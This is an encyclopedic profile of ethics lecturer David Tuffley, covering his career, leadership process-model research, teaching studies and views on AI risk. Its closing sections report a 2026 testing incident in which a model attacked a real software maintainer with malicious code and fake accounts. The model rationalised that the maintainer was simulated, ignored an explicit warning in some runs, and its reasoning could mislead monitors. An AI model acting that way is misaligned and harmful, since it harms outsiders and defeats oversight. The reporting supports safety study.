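# David Tuffley: career, research, teaching and public writing

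## Who is David Tuffley, and what path led to Griffith University?

David Tuffley is an Australian academic who teaches and writes about the ethics and social effects of technology at Griffith University, a public university in south-east Queensland. He works in its School of Information and Communication Technology (ICT), and his latest recorded title is Senior Lecturer in Applied Ethics and CyberSecurity. In Australia, a senior lecturer ranks above a lecturer and below an associate professor. Tuffley also comments on technology for newspapers, radio and television, and founded a publishing business, Altiora Publications. He started out as a health surveyor in country Queensland, and later took an arts degree, spent years in the IT industry in Australia and the United Kingdom, and earned a doctorate in software engineering.

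Most public information about David Tuffley's career comes from short biographical notes published by event organisers, publishers and booksellers. The notes share long runs of wording, so they probably go back to text that Tuffley supplied, and agreement between them is weak confirmation. They are consistent on degrees and job titles but give few dates, and some of those conflict. AbeBooks' *David Tuffley*, an author page at the online bookseller, gives 1991 as the founding year of Altiora, while Healthed's *David Tuffley*, a profile on a medical education site, gives 1994 in an almost identical sentence.

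### Applied ethics and socio-technical studies

For several years Tuffley's job title included two fields, one of which was applied ethics. Applied ethics is the use of moral reasoning to work out what somebody ought to do, or what the law ought to require, in a particular situation, whereas ethical theory is the study of what makes any act right or wrong. In Tuffley's case, the practical questions are those that arise when people build and use technology.

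In an article for a Griffith law journal, *Human Intelligence + Artificial Intelligence = Human Potential*, Tuffley (2019) asks who should be responsible for what a person does with the help of AI. He compares AI to older machines. In the time a walker covers eight kilometres, a driver might cover 800 and an air traveller 8,000, yet the driver and the pilot remain responsible for what their vehicles do. He argues that AI extends human ability in the same way, so the laws that apply to an unaided person might simply extend to the "augmented" one.

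The argument depends on the augmentation not being independent of the person using it. Anyone who thinks an AI system can act in ways that neither its user nor its programmer chose will reject the comparison with a car. Tuffley's partial reply is that people write the code that governs how an AI behaves. He therefore wants the law to forbid programming an AI to do harm, whether through negligence or by design, with a possible exception for narrowly constrained military uses.

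Socio-technical studies examines how technology and the people and institutions that use it shape each other. The same article gives an example from legal work. Large law firms employ many junior associates on document discovery, the search through files for material that bears on a case, and Tuffley argues that the number of associates has probably given those firms an edge over smaller rivals. Data-analysis software now does much of the routine searching in a fraction of the time, and as smaller firms adopt it, that edge shrinks. Explaining this change requires looking at both the software and how firms are staffed.

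He applies the same thinking to individuals. He calls people who look at their phones a hundred times a day functional cyborgs already, even without an implant, because they have extended their minds into the device. He cites "The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, for that idea.

Some researchers use "socio-technical" more narrowly. Brian Whitworth and Aldo de Moor edited the *Handbook of Research on Socio-Technical Design and Social Networking Systems* (2009), whose stated subject is how to combine society and technology successfully. Its description sets aside the question of "how technology harms or helps society". Tuffley's chapter, *Leadership of Integrated Teams in Virtual Environments*, fits this definition well because it addresses a design problem. It describes a "socio-technical gap" between how remote project teams use leadership and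 how their technology supports it, and offers a leadership model to help close that gap.

By 2019 his main concern had shifted to the social impact of technology, with a special interest in AI and the future of employment, according to the author note to the law journal article. This is much closer to the question set aside in the handbook. In his case, "socio-technical studies" therefore covers both his earlier work on making technology and teams function together and his rather different later work on how technology affects people.

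### Health surveying, an arts degree and the IT industry

The earliest known stage of David Tuffley's career, which most biographical notes omit, was in health surveying. According to Integrity 20's *David Tuffley*, a speaker note for an October 2016 panel on machine ethics, he completed an Associate Diploma in Health Surveying at the Queensland Institute of Technology, now the Queensland University of Technology. He then worked as a health surveyor in Ayr, a sugar town on the north Queensland coast, and Charleville, far inland in the state's south-west. Health surveyors, now usually called environmental health officers in Australia, inspect such things as food premises and sanitation.

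The years 1978 to 1981, given in brackets after the two towns, probably refer to the work and may also cover the study. No other date for the diploma is on record.

Tuffley then went to the University of Queensland in the 1980s and took a Bachelor of Arts in psychology, English literature and anthropology. The notes do not give the year of the degree or his reason for leaving public health. Integrity 20 and the World Science Festival, in the biography for his 2017 appearance, both describe him as having come "to the tech world from the Humanities". This description leaves out his earlier job in health surveying, which was technical and regulatory, but it fits his later research, much of which concerned how people lead and motivate one another and had little to do with code.

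Tuffley's IT career is the hardest part to establish. According to the festival biography, he worked as an IT consultant in Australia and the United Kingdom before entering academia, and in 2017 he was still consulting when he was not teaching. The 2019 author note instead describes him as employed in IT by several large public and private organisations in the two countries until about the midpoint of his working life. Both accounts can be true, since consultants work inside large organisations. Neither names an employer, a project or a year.

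The note describes that period as "the first half of his career". Counting from the health surveying job in 1978 to the note of 2019, that half would have ended around 1998 or 1999, though this is only a rough guide because Tuffley may have been counting from his first IT job. The founding of Altiora points to a similar period, since both dates given for it fall in the first half of the 1990s. Healthed adds that the business's titles on managing software projects have sold continuously since then. If so, Tuffley was publishing on software practice for more than a decade before his earliest dated academic paper.

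### Research degrees and the Software Quality Institute

Tuffley holds three qualifications from Griffith: a Master of Philosophy in information systems, a PhD in software engineering, and a Graduate Certificate in Higher Education, a qualification in university teaching. No award year is on record for any of them. The master's and the doctorate are research degrees, which normally end in a thesis, but the biographical notes don't list thesis titles or supervisors.

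His publications narrow the dates a little. *A Process Driven Approach to Modelling Leadership*, by Tuffley and Turner, cites a paper on running integrated teams according to an international standard for assessing processes, which Tuffley gave at a conference in Luxembourg in 2006, so he was doing research in this area by then. The article is undated on the journal's site, but it cites a standard issued in 2010, so it can't be older than that. Its author note calls him "Dr." The first firmly dated source to do so is a Griffith University notice for a public talk on 11 June 2015, so he had the doctorate by that day, and quite possibly several years earlier.

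Tuffley's doctoral thesis was probably about teams and leadership. This is an inference from his papers: from 2006 into the early 2010s he repeatedly wrote about both, in the formal terms that software engineers use for processes. The date of the doctorate is harder to guess.

The article with Turner also has the earliest description of Tuffley's position at Griffith, as a Senior Consultant with the Software Quality Institute and a Lecturer in the School of ICT. People around the institute were heavily involved in software standards, and it may have been the university's base for that work. One of them, Terry Rout, wrote a paper with Tuffley for a Canberra conference in August 2009. Rout was a senior lecturer at Griffith and, according to PSM's *Biography*, chaired the Australian Committee for Software Engineering Standards. He also sat on the management board of SPICE, an international project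 on judging how capably organisations develop software. Rout may have supervised Tuffley's doctorate, but the only evidence is the shared paper and the shared institute.

The consultancy post makes Tuffley's move from industry look less abrupt than the short biographies suggest. He kept advising while he taught, and his research dealt with a problem that project managers face. He also wrote with people outside software engineering. While at Griffith's Nathan campus in Brisbane, he wrote *Optimizing Engineering Project Governance for Sustainability* (Tuffley, Wong and Houghton, 2012) with an accounting academic from Macquarie University and a colleague from Griffith's business school.

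### From software quality to ethics and cybersecurity

By June 2015 Tuffley's title had changed. The notice for that month's talk at Brisbane Square Library described him as a lecturer in Applied Ethics and Socio-Technical Studies and didn't mention the Software Quality Institute. The change therefore came between the article with Turner and the middle of 2015. Neither Tuffley nor the university seems to have explained it publicly. It may have reflected a shift in his teaching that was already complete, or it may have started one.

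Tuffley seems to have been promoted within about two years. He was listed as a lecturer in the 2015 notice, and for its 2017 event the World Science Festival listed him as a Senior Lecturer in the same two fields. Event notes are often careless about academic rank, but these two texts match almost word for word, down to the phrase about educating the next generation of IT professionals, and the rank is one of the few differences. Somebody appears to have updated the earlier text, probably because his rank had changed.

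Mount Gravatt News' *Robots*, a local newspaper item before one of his festival talks, described him more loosely as "senior lecturer in ICT", naming his school rather than his subject. The law journal used his full title in May 2019.

Cybersecurity later replaced socio-technical studies in his title. *About the Author*, the note in his open textbook *Beyond Coding*, lists him as a Senior Lecturer in Applied Ethics and CyberSecurity (Tuffley, 2025). The change came between May 2019 and 2025, and his biographies suggest it was not at the very end of that period. The Healthed biography already has the cybersecurity title, and it is probably older than the textbook's because its figures are lower. It gives his articles 2.25 million readers, compared with 2.75 million in the textbook and over 3 million at AbeBooks, and the count of his books rises in the same order. This dating assumes that the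 figures only ever went up.

It is less clear what the new half of his title, cybersecurity, means in practice. The fullest hint comes from *David Tuffley*, an undated note on State of Digital Publishing, a site for the publishing trade. It lists his expertise as the ethics of technology, AI in particular, and "managing data breaches in the cybersecurity domain". Handling a breach is partly an ethical and organisational matter, since somebody has to decide whom to tell and how soon. On that reading, Tuffley was applying ethics to a new set of cases and had not become a specialist in technical defence.

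The later notes also list Tuffley as a Senior Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a British body that is now part of Advance HE. Its fellowships recognise university teachers, and senior fellowship is the third of four grades. The notes from 2015, 2016 and 2017 do not include it, so he may well have gained it afterwards, though a short biography can leave things out. According to his profile, since 2016 he has also spent a month each year at Humboldt University in Berlin and in the San Francisco Bay Area, studying how those places innovate. These were probably study visits, as the profile does not mention an appointment at Humboldt.

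Tuffley probably still holds the Griffith post in late 2026. Healthed still listed him as a senior lecturer in mid-2026, on a page that also advertised a webcast for 4 August. However, the profile text is clearly some years older than the advertisement, and the last dated statement of his position is in the 2025 textbook.

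## What did Tuffley's academic research set out to do?

In his main research project, David Tuffley tried to describe leadership in the form that software engineers use for their own processes, so that a project manager could learn it step by step and an assessor could check how well the manager was doing it. He was mainly interested in virtual teams, whose members work together at a distance using information and communication technology. He published about a dozen papers on the project and its methods between 2006 and 2018. From 2013 he also published research on first-year university students and on access to the internet, mostly with Amy Antonio of the University of Southern Queensland.

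The leadership project addressed a problem in the software industry. Tuffley explains in *Optimising virtual team leadership in global software development* (2012) that a company short of skilled staff can hire them overseas, but then has to learn to manage a virtual team. He and two colleagues gave two more reasons for wanting such teams to work. Their members don't have to travel, which cuts carbon emissions, and people in developing countries can compete for jobs in richer ones. They recommended the leadership model as a way to make projects greener and access to work fairer. They measured neither effect, and both depend on the model improving how virtual teams run.

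### Can leadership be described as a process?

Tuffley (2010) argued in *Defining Leadership as Process Reference Model* that leadership is a skill people can learn, although many people regard it as innate. He also argued that he could set it out as a process reference model, which describes an activity as a set of processes, each with a purpose and observable outcomes.

Tuffley argues that it should be possible to describe leadership as a process, because people can teach and learn leadership and anyone who properly understands an activity can describe it as a process. For the first premise, he cites the management writers Peter Drucker and Warren Bennis. He supports the second with a remark by W. Edwards Deming, a pioneer of quality control, that people who can't describe what they are doing as a process don't know what they are doing.

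People learn many things that they can't explain, such as riding a bicycle or speaking their first language. The fact that people learn leadership therefore doesn't show that anyone understands it in the sense that Deming's remark requires. Despite this gap between the premises, Tuffley (2011) reasons directly from one to the other in *Engineering Organisational Behaviour with Design Research*: "If leadership can be learned, it should be describable as a process."

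The premise about understanding is also doubtful. If a rough list of steps counts as a description, people can describe almost anything as a process. "Choose a goal, tell the team, get them to agree" is a process, but someone who follows it may still lead badly. If the description must be detailed enough for a reader to do the task well, the premise is probably false, because a lot of skilled judgement can't be broken down into steps. Deming's remark is more convincing for factory work, where the aim is to do the same thing every time, than for decisions a leader makes once.

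Tuffley and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the part of the process where leaders sift through alternative versions of a solution and settle on a plan that seems feasible arguably "can't be captured". They think a process model becomes useful once the group has agreed what to do. This is a sensible limit, but much of what people call leadership happens before that point, and the first process in their own model is about forming a vision.

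### The model and its "Vision" process

Two international standards govern the form of the model. Under ISO/IEC 15504, which deals with process assessment, each process in a reference model must have a purpose and a set of outcomes that are just enough to achieve it. Under ISO/IEC 24774, which covers how to write the descriptions, the purpose should state a goal, and each outcome should be something an observer could confirm, such as a finished document or a changed state of affairs.

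Tuffley and Turner describe the model as fully conforming to both. This means that it has the right form, but a model of a process that doesn't work could conform just as fully. At the time, ISO/IEC 24774 was only a technical report offering guidelines. It became a full standard with ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2021), which has "specification" in its title instead of "guidelines".

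A process assessment model goes with the reference model and lists the evidence that an assessor should look for. It adds base practices, which are the things people do to bring about the outcomes, and work products, which are mostly documents that go into the process or come out of it. In the version that Tuffley and colleagues published, the Vision process looks like this:

| Element | Content for the Vision process |
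|---|---|
| Purpose | Create and communicate a shared vision in a way that inspires people to realise it |
| Outcomes | (1) A vision of the goals exists; (2) the team knows the vision; (3) the team is committed to it |
| Base practices | The leader imagines a desirable future, communicates it so that the team expects good things, and obtains the team's commitment |
| Work products | Inputs: business goals and customer requirements. Outputs: a team charter, "imperative objectives" and a project plan |

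An assessor would ask the project manager for the charter, the objectives and the plan, but these are all evidence for outcome 1. The published example includes nothing to show that the leader communicated the vision or that the team is committed to it. The next process, Objectives, lists "commitment to vision" as an output of team briefings and quarterly reviews, but the assessor would still need evidence of that commitment.

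An earlier draft of Vision was closer to what people usually mean by leadership. It called vision an aspect of charisma, and one of its outcomes was that the leader becomes committed enough to withstand setbacks. As evidence for that outcome, two of the four reviewers wrote "n/a" and the other two mentioned briefings and regular meetings. The later version drops charisma and describes the team's commitment instead of the leader's. This may just be good editing, but the revision seems to have removed the part of leadership that was hardest to observe, as one would expect if some of leadership is hard to describe.

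The whole model has three groups of processes. The individual group includes Vision and Objectives, along with integrity, action-orientation, intelligence, individualised consideration and management-by-exception (stepping in only when something goes wrong). The team group covers ordinary management tasks such as recruitment, roles and rules, and the organisation group covers a team's relations with the rest of the business. The team processes fit the format well, but integrity and intelligence fit it badly because they are traits rather than things a leader does.

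Tuffley therefore proposed a new category, the Reference Model of Organisational Behavior, for models that describe how people behave in pursuit of goals. He and his co-authors say their model meets the ordinary criteria as well, so the new category is mostly a change of emphasis. They also hoped to use it for culture and innovation.

The paper gives two different sizes for the model. Its table lists 20 processes (seven individual, ten team and three organisational), but the text refers to Vision and "the other 15", which makes 16. The authors had merged several processes after a review, so the table and the text may come from different versions.

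### How Tuffley tested the model

Tuffley developed the model through design research, a method in which researchers build something, then repeatedly review and revise it. The model went through six reviews by practitioners and process experts over 18 months, including a check against ISO/IEC 24774.

He also used Behavior Engineering, a method that the software engineer Geoff Dromey devised to find errors and ambiguities in software requirements. An analyst turns each statement into a small diagram showing who or what acts and under which conditions, then joins the diagrams into a single tree. If a diagram doesn't fit, the wording probably has a gap or a contradiction. Tuffley and Wen (2011), in *Behavior Engineering for the Analysis and Verification of Processes*, argue that the method would work for processes in any branch of engineering. The method can show that a model is clear and consistent,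 but not that the advice in it is good.

A focus group of four people then spent a day on version 1.0. Tuffley and colleagues describe the group in one passage as two project managers and two experts on process models, and in another as four project managers, each running a virtual team, two from university IT and two from defence contractors. In both passages the session led to version 1.1, so they are probably about the same group. If the first description is right, two of the four may never have managed the kind of team the model is for.

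A group like this is good at finding faults. Its members had the authors merge some processes, put the rest in a more natural order and add material on virtual teams. They also agreed the model would be useful, and each asked for a copy.

That agreement is weak evidence. If only 47% of project managers would find the model useful, four picked at random would still all approve about one time in twenty. So by the usual statistical standard, even a unanimous group of four can't rule out that most managers would not find it useful. These four also discussed the model together, and they judged it from reading it, without having used it to lead a team.

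An assessment under ISO/IEC 15504 has two dimensions. The process dimension covers whether people achieve the outcomes at all, and the capability dimension covers how well an organisation plans, controls and standardises the work. In 2012 the authors acknowledged that they didn't yet know whether evidence about leadership would be distinct enough for the capability dimension, and thought they could find out only through trial assessments. Without such evidence, they said, a customer could not yet use the model to judge a supplier's management.

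In *Can 'Soft' Organisational Problems be solved by 'Hard' Process Reference Models?*, Tuffley (2013) added a three-level capability dimension, reported preliminary trials at Griffith, and now called the model mature. In *Enhancing Managers' Leadership Capabilities with a Leadership Process Reference Model*, however, Tuffley (2018) described an ongoing project and gave preliminary findings from its validation.

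Much of the 2018 chapter was probably written early in the project, since the newest work it cites dates from 2004. This may explain the apparent step backwards. Tuffley doesn't appear to have published a comparison between teams whose leaders used the model and teams whose leaders did not, which would be the most important study.

### Goal setting and Scoop.it

In Tuffley's research on students, the lecturer does something very like the Vision process, with a class instead of a project team. Tuffley and Antonio (2013), in *First year engagement and retention*, tried to persuade 258 new IT students to see their degree as a route to an ideal career rather than an endless series of assignments. For 20 minutes in each of the first four lectures, the lecturer talked about new technologies and the people who excel in them. Students then explored a career using Scoop.it, a website for collecting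 and sharing web pages about a topic. Of the students surveyed, 63.4% said the exercise had made them more committed to finishing their degree.

Three later papers almost certainly describe the same class, so their agreement is not independent replication. They report the same number of students, the same assignment and nearly the same answers, from between 82 and 89 respondents. Students had four weeks to collect at least five items on Scoop.it, for 10% of their mark. They then had two more weeks to write a 1,000-word essay and justify five of their items, for another 20%.

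The best evidence comes from what the whole class did. In *Creating engagement and cultivating information literacy skills via Scoop.it*, Antonio, Tuffley and Martin (2013) found that 236 of the 258 students collected more than the minimum and that 206 reused items from other people's pages without being required to. The researchers took this as a sign of motivation. It may be, but they graded the pages partly on overall quality, so some students probably just wanted a better mark.

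The survey results were mixed. *First year university student engagement using digital curation and career goal setting* (Antonio and Tuffley, 2015) reported that 75% of respondents enjoyed using Scoop.it, but only 45% said it had helped clarify their career goals and 30% said it had not. The authors concluded that combining goal setting with technology is a successful strategy. But there was no comparison group, and these questions were about Scoop.it, so the answers can't show whether the lecturer's talks added anything. Only a third of the class replied, which the authors point out is normal for an online survey, but more engaged students may have been more likely to answer.

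Scoop.it did less to connect students with each other. In Antonio and Tuffley's *Creating educational networking opportunities with Scoop.it* (2014), 71% of respondents had reused other people's items, but only 20% agreed that the task had helped them to network with others in the course, and 39% disagreed. This paper also contains a slip, as the text gives 62 as the number of respondents who would use Scoop.it in another situation, but the figures in the table add up to 52.

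The results on information literacy, the ability to find and judge information, were the least clear. Among 84 respondents, 36 felt able to judge the value of digital content and 19 did not. Antonio and colleagues acknowledged that they had recorded only students' opinions of their own skills, and that measuring the skills would require tests before and after the task. University rules limited the essay to peer-reviewed sources, which Scoop.it rarely found, and several students complained that this made the collecting pointless. Two years later, in *Promoting information literacy in higher education through digital curation*, Antonio and Tuffley (2015) argued that such tools can be effective at building these skills, although their survey had not shown this.

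This work aimed to keep students enrolled, and the obvious test is whether they stayed. In 2013 the authors proposed a follow-up for when the class neared graduation, and in 2015 they were still planning one. Tuffley and Brent (2019), in *Embedding Employability into an Information Technology Curriculum Using PebblePad*, built on the original study but cited no follow-up.

In 2017, Tuffley and Brent had a new first-year class write a career plan of at least 500 words in PebblePad, an online workbook. Their template encouraged specific goals, such as becoming a recognised expert in AI with a record of innovation in machine learning, rather than vague ones such as "I want to make robots". As evidence, they quote 13 comments from the course evaluation, none of them critical. Only one mentions PebblePad, and several are about the course as a whole. The chapter describes a reasonable teaching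 idea that some students liked, and it again leaves the long-term effects to future research.

### Women's access to the internet

Antonio and Tuffley (2014), in *The Gender Digital Divide in Developing Countries*, reviewed the evidence on the gap in digital access between women and men in poorer countries. They wanted to know how much women there use the internet, what helps or prevents them, how they might benefit and what could reduce the inequality. They grouped the obstacles into four kinds: exclusion from technical education and design, lack of free time, social norms that favour men, and financial or institutional constraints.

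The most informative result in the review comes from a study of African countries. In Kenya, 21% of men and 11% of women in the sample had used the internet in 2007–08. Once the researchers allowed for literacy, income and whether people were working or studying, the gap between the sexes disappeared in most of the countries. This suggests that women were offline largely because they had less schooling, work and money. The result supports the review's emphasis on education, but also suggests that computer training alone would not be enough.

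Antonio and Tuffley acknowledge that they found very little empirical research and relied on reports from bodies such as the World Bank and Intel. Their information on programmes meant to close the gap came mostly from online newspapers and interviews with the programmes' founders, and they note that nobody had tested whether the programmes worked.

The review also seems to have misreported an important figure. According to the review, 25% of women in developing countries lacked internet access, and 45% in sub-Saharan Africa. In *Digital literacy in the developing world*, an article for the news and analysis site The Conversation, Antonio and Tuffley (2014) instead say that women were 25% less likely than men to be online, with a gap of 45% in sub-Saharan Africa. The article is almost certainly right, since the review's version would mean that three-quarters of women in developing countries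 already had access.

The pair wrote nine papers together between 2013 and 2016, including one with Neil Martin. Others dealt with computer-based feedback on assignments and with older people's use of technology. The last, in 2016, was about ethics in the information age, which by then was also part of Tuffley's job title.

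## What does Tuffley teach about ethics, and how well does the reasoning hold?

David Tuffley teaches IT students to ask whom a technology might harm and whether those people have agreed to its use. In 2019 he turned these concerns into a three-question test adapted from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, and argued that people can manage the risks of AI if they stay in control. The questions are useful, but the rule he published for combining them gives wrong answers, and even a corrected version is too strict. His argument about AI holds fairly well for conventional software and less well for models that learn their behaviour through training.

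### What students learn

Tuffley first published *Beyond Coding*, a textbook on the non-technical skills of IT work, on Amazon in May 2024. Griffith University released an updated, free version in December 2025. According to the library notice *New open access textbook*, the university will use it in the course 1004ICT Professional ICT Practice.

The sixth chapter, *Professional Ethics & Responsibility*, shows most clearly what Tuffley teaches students about ethics. It covers ethical decisions, data protection, copyright and licensing, companies' duties to society, and conduct at work. Much of it is practical. For instance, students learn that a commercial program built on a library with a GPL licence may have to become open source, whereas the MIT licence has no such condition. They also learn to notice conflicts of interest, such as a cloud provider offering free training to the team that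 is choosing a provider. He advises reporting the conflict and stepping back from the decision.

He introduces two ethical theories for harder cases. Utilitarians favour whatever does the most good for the most people, while deontologists hold that people have a duty to follow moral rules. He recommends the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional body for computing, as a source of such rules. He then applies both theories to facial recognition in public places. A utilitarian would weigh better security and faster policing against the loss of privacy, possible misuse and the uneven effect on different communities. A deontologist would ask whether using the technology respects human dignity and treats people as ends in themselves.

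Students who work through both theories will probably notice more, but the chapter gives no method for choosing between the theories when they disagree. Tuffley tells students to aim for a well-reasoned decision they can defend, because grey areas have no perfect solution. This advice is reasonable for beginners, but a student who already likes facial recognition could use whichever theory supports it.

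The chapter also wrongly states that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires explicit consent for data collection. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for handling personal data. An employer that has to keep tax records on its staff, for example, doesn't need their consent.

Tuffley presents ethics here as "survival in the real world", because poor judgement can end a career. He takes a loftier view in *The Ethical Technologist*, an undated article for Griffith University's professional learning site. It describes an ethical person as someone who behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and who has absorbed ethical principles so well that they already know what to do. He also discusses the ethics of organisations, including their unwritten habits, and of societies, which express their ethics in laws and customs.

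The two approaches lead to different advice. The article mentions dilemmas in which someone knows the right thing to do but the consequences of doing it would be unacceptable. If the point of ethics is to protect a career, an engineer who would be fired for reporting a dangerous fault has no reason to report it, but the article's ideal of integrity provides one. The textbook is more sensible about self-knowledge, since it warns that conflicts of interest can influence people unconsciously. Someone with a conflict of interest therefore needs outside advice, even if they are sure they know how to behave.

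### A test in three questions

In his 2019 law journal article, Tuffley proposed three principles for using any technology. He adapted them from Kant's categorical imperatives, which are moral requirements that apply unconditionally. Before using a technology, a person should ask:

1. Would it be acceptable if everyone did it?
2. Will it harm, diminish or dehumanise anyone, including strangers?
3. Do I have the informed consent of the people it will affect?

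Tuffley writes that if the answer to any of these questions is "no", the use is arguably unethical. This works for universality and consent, but it is the wrong way round for harm, where "no" is the good answer. Taken literally, the rule makes every harmless use of technology arguably unethical. This is obviously a drafting slip, and he could fix it by asking "Can I do this without harming, diminishing or dehumanising anyone?" He repeats the questions later in the article as guidelines for developers, without the faulty rule.

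The corrected test can be applied, for example, to a shop that scans the face of everyone who enters and compares it with photographs of suspected thieves.

If every shop did this, people couldn't buy groceries without a face scan. If the shops also shared their lists, one mistaken entry could shut someone out of them all. A manager who thinks only about one shop could easily miss this, so the universality question is useful. But the answer depends on how the manager describes the plan. "Every shop scans every face" sounds bad, while "every shop takes modest steps to protect its staff" sounds fine, and both could describe the same cameras. Philosophers have long made this objection to Kant's test, which asks whether a person could consistently will that everyone act on the same principle. Tuffley's word "acceptable" is looser still, and most people would probably answer by imagining the consequences.

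The shop does badly on harm. Suppose 5,000 people visit in a day, two of them are on the list, and the system wrongly matches one in every thousand innocent visitors. It will flag about five innocent people and at most two suspects, so most of the people staff confront will have done nothing wrong.

However, cars, aircraft and medicines also harm some people, so they would fail the corrected question too. Later in the article, Tuffley takes a utilitarian view and argues that if a technology saves a million lives for every person it kills, society should reduce the risk instead of banning the technology. He can't consistently hold this and also treat harm to a single stranger as decisive. He would need to say which harms count, perhaps those that a better design could have avoided.

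The shop also fails to get meaningful consent. A sign at the door tells customers about the cameras, but the system may scan them before they read it, and people who need the only pharmacy in town can't easily go elsewhere. Yet a thief wouldn't consent to an ordinary security guard either, so a strict consent rule would forbid nearly all security. Some of Kant's modern followers ask instead whether the people affected could agree to the principle behind an action. That test would allow the guard but probably not secret face scanning.

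The corrected test therefore rules out the shop's system, but it would also rule out many things that almost everyone accepts. It works better as a list of things to investigate than as a rule for deciding.

*The Ethical Technologist* has a shorter version, which is probably later because the article gives Tuffley's cybersecurity title. In this version, developers must tell people the consequences of using a technology and get their informed consent, and the technology must not harm the user. This states the harm condition the right way round but protects only users. In the shop example, the retailer is the user, but the customers are the people at risk. The 2019 question was better here because it explicitly covered strangers.

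### Why Tuffley thinks people can manage AI

Tuffley's main argument about AI, in the same law journal article, is that it is a tool that is neither good nor bad in itself, so what matters is how people use it. His example is a woman in Japan whose doctors first misdiagnosed her rare leukaemia. An AI system compared her genome with more than 20 million cancer studies and reached the correct diagnosis in under 20 minutes. Tuffley credits the combination of doctors and machine, and wants AI to remain a helper "with humans always in overall control".

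He groups the risks into programming errors, cyber-attacks and instructions that an AI takes too literally, and argues that each is manageable.

On programming errors, he compares software engineers to civil engineers, who he says can guarantee that a bridge will stand if they follow the right process. He adds that people can trust the developers of the software that flies passenger aircraft. "Guarantee" is too strong, although aviation has an excellent safety record. The article came out in May 2019, two months after the second of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which together killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the aircraft's nose down, largely following a specification that was itself dangerous.

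Tuffley argues that defenders against cyber-attacks must be doing something right, because the computerised world keeps running. He also recommends blockchain, which keeps copies of a record on many computers so that an attacker would have to change them all at once. Blockchain can protect records from tampering, but it doesn't stop an attacker from feeding an AI system misleading text. In a prompt injection, for instance, someone hides instructions in a web page or file in the hope that an AI model will follow them.

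Tuffley discusses a thought experiment about an AI that takes its instructions too literally. The owners of a furniture factory tell the AI running it to maximise efficiency, so it replaces the human workers with robots and eventually exterminates humanity. Tuffley replies that the people who set this up would have to be highly intelligent yet wilfully ignorant of the obvious problems. He finds a hospital a more realistic example, but doubts that one would let an AI make life-and-death decisions in intensive care without medical staff, given the threat of lawsuits and bad publicity.

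These incentives are real, but hospitals also want to save money and time. If a machine's recommendations are usually correct, staff may gradually stop checking them before approving them. Humans could then be formally in charge of every decision but have very little control.

Tuffley also argues that humanity has managed dangerous technologies since the discovery of fire, and has not destroyed itself even with modern weapons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only people whose civilisation has survived can look back on its record, and they would see survival even if the odds had been poor. The record with nuclear weapons is also short, at only about 80 years.

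He turns to the IEEE for detailed guidance. This professional body, with about 420,000 members, drew up eight principles for AI after wide consultation. He likes this bottom-up approach and expects the principles to evolve.

### Learned behaviour and the 2026 incident

The comparison with bridges assumes that engineers specify how their product should behave and then check that it does. Conventional software mostly works like this, and a programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines of code. Developers of a modern AI model write the code that trains it, choose the data and decide what to reward. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. Nobody writes most of the resulting behaviour, so there is no line of code to correct. Developers can test the model, but not in every situation in which it might be used.

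An incident in July 2026 shows why this matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that, in the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was not involved in the test, and no real-world harm resulted.

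The behaviour occurred more than once. AISI's *Incident Report* counts unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine such runs to Mythos 5, which attempted 43.

AISI's researchers then replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Even with 16 such edits, the model continued the attack in all 25 runs. Yet when the researchers separately asked it about the situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.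 With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%.

Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence of a planted character, although many human programmers use one. All the invalid arguments the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets the model finish its task, but describe their evidence for this as indirect.

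None of Tuffley's three risks fully covers this case. No faulty line of code is known, and the model itself carried out the attack. The furniture factory is the closest match, since in both cases a machine pursues its goal beyond the limits people intended. But Tuffley dismissed that scenario because he thought only wilfully ignorant people would create it, and the people involved here were specialists in AI risk. He may well be right that AI is incapable of malice, but a model can do the same damage without it by pursuing a task too aggressively.

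The incident also weakens his comparison between an AI user and the driver of a car, because nobody at AISI chose to attack the maintainer. The AI created fake accounts to reach its goal, whereas a car doesn't choose its own methods.

Human control is also harder if a model's reasoning misleads the people or programs monitoring it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

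### What Tuffley could reply

Tuffley claimed that the risks were manageable, not that nothing would go wrong. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The test conditions were also unusually permissive, because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. AISI has since improved its security and monitoring, and now argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave.

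He could also defend his view of responsibility. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they never wanted. Similarly, the law could hold companies responsible for negligent training or testing even when nobody chose the harm. Tuffley's 2019 proposal already covered negligent development, so he would only need to extend it from programming to training.

Tests of later models offer him some further support. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the drop reflects better conduct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the code in 32% of runs, although it usually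 stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The reply rebuts the view that the incident proves AI uncontrollable, but it doesn't show that good engineering can guarantee a model's behaviour. The hour also began at the discovery, after the models had already acted against real people. Containment is easier in a laboratory than in ordinary use, where people often want an AI agent to have access to their email, files and the internet.

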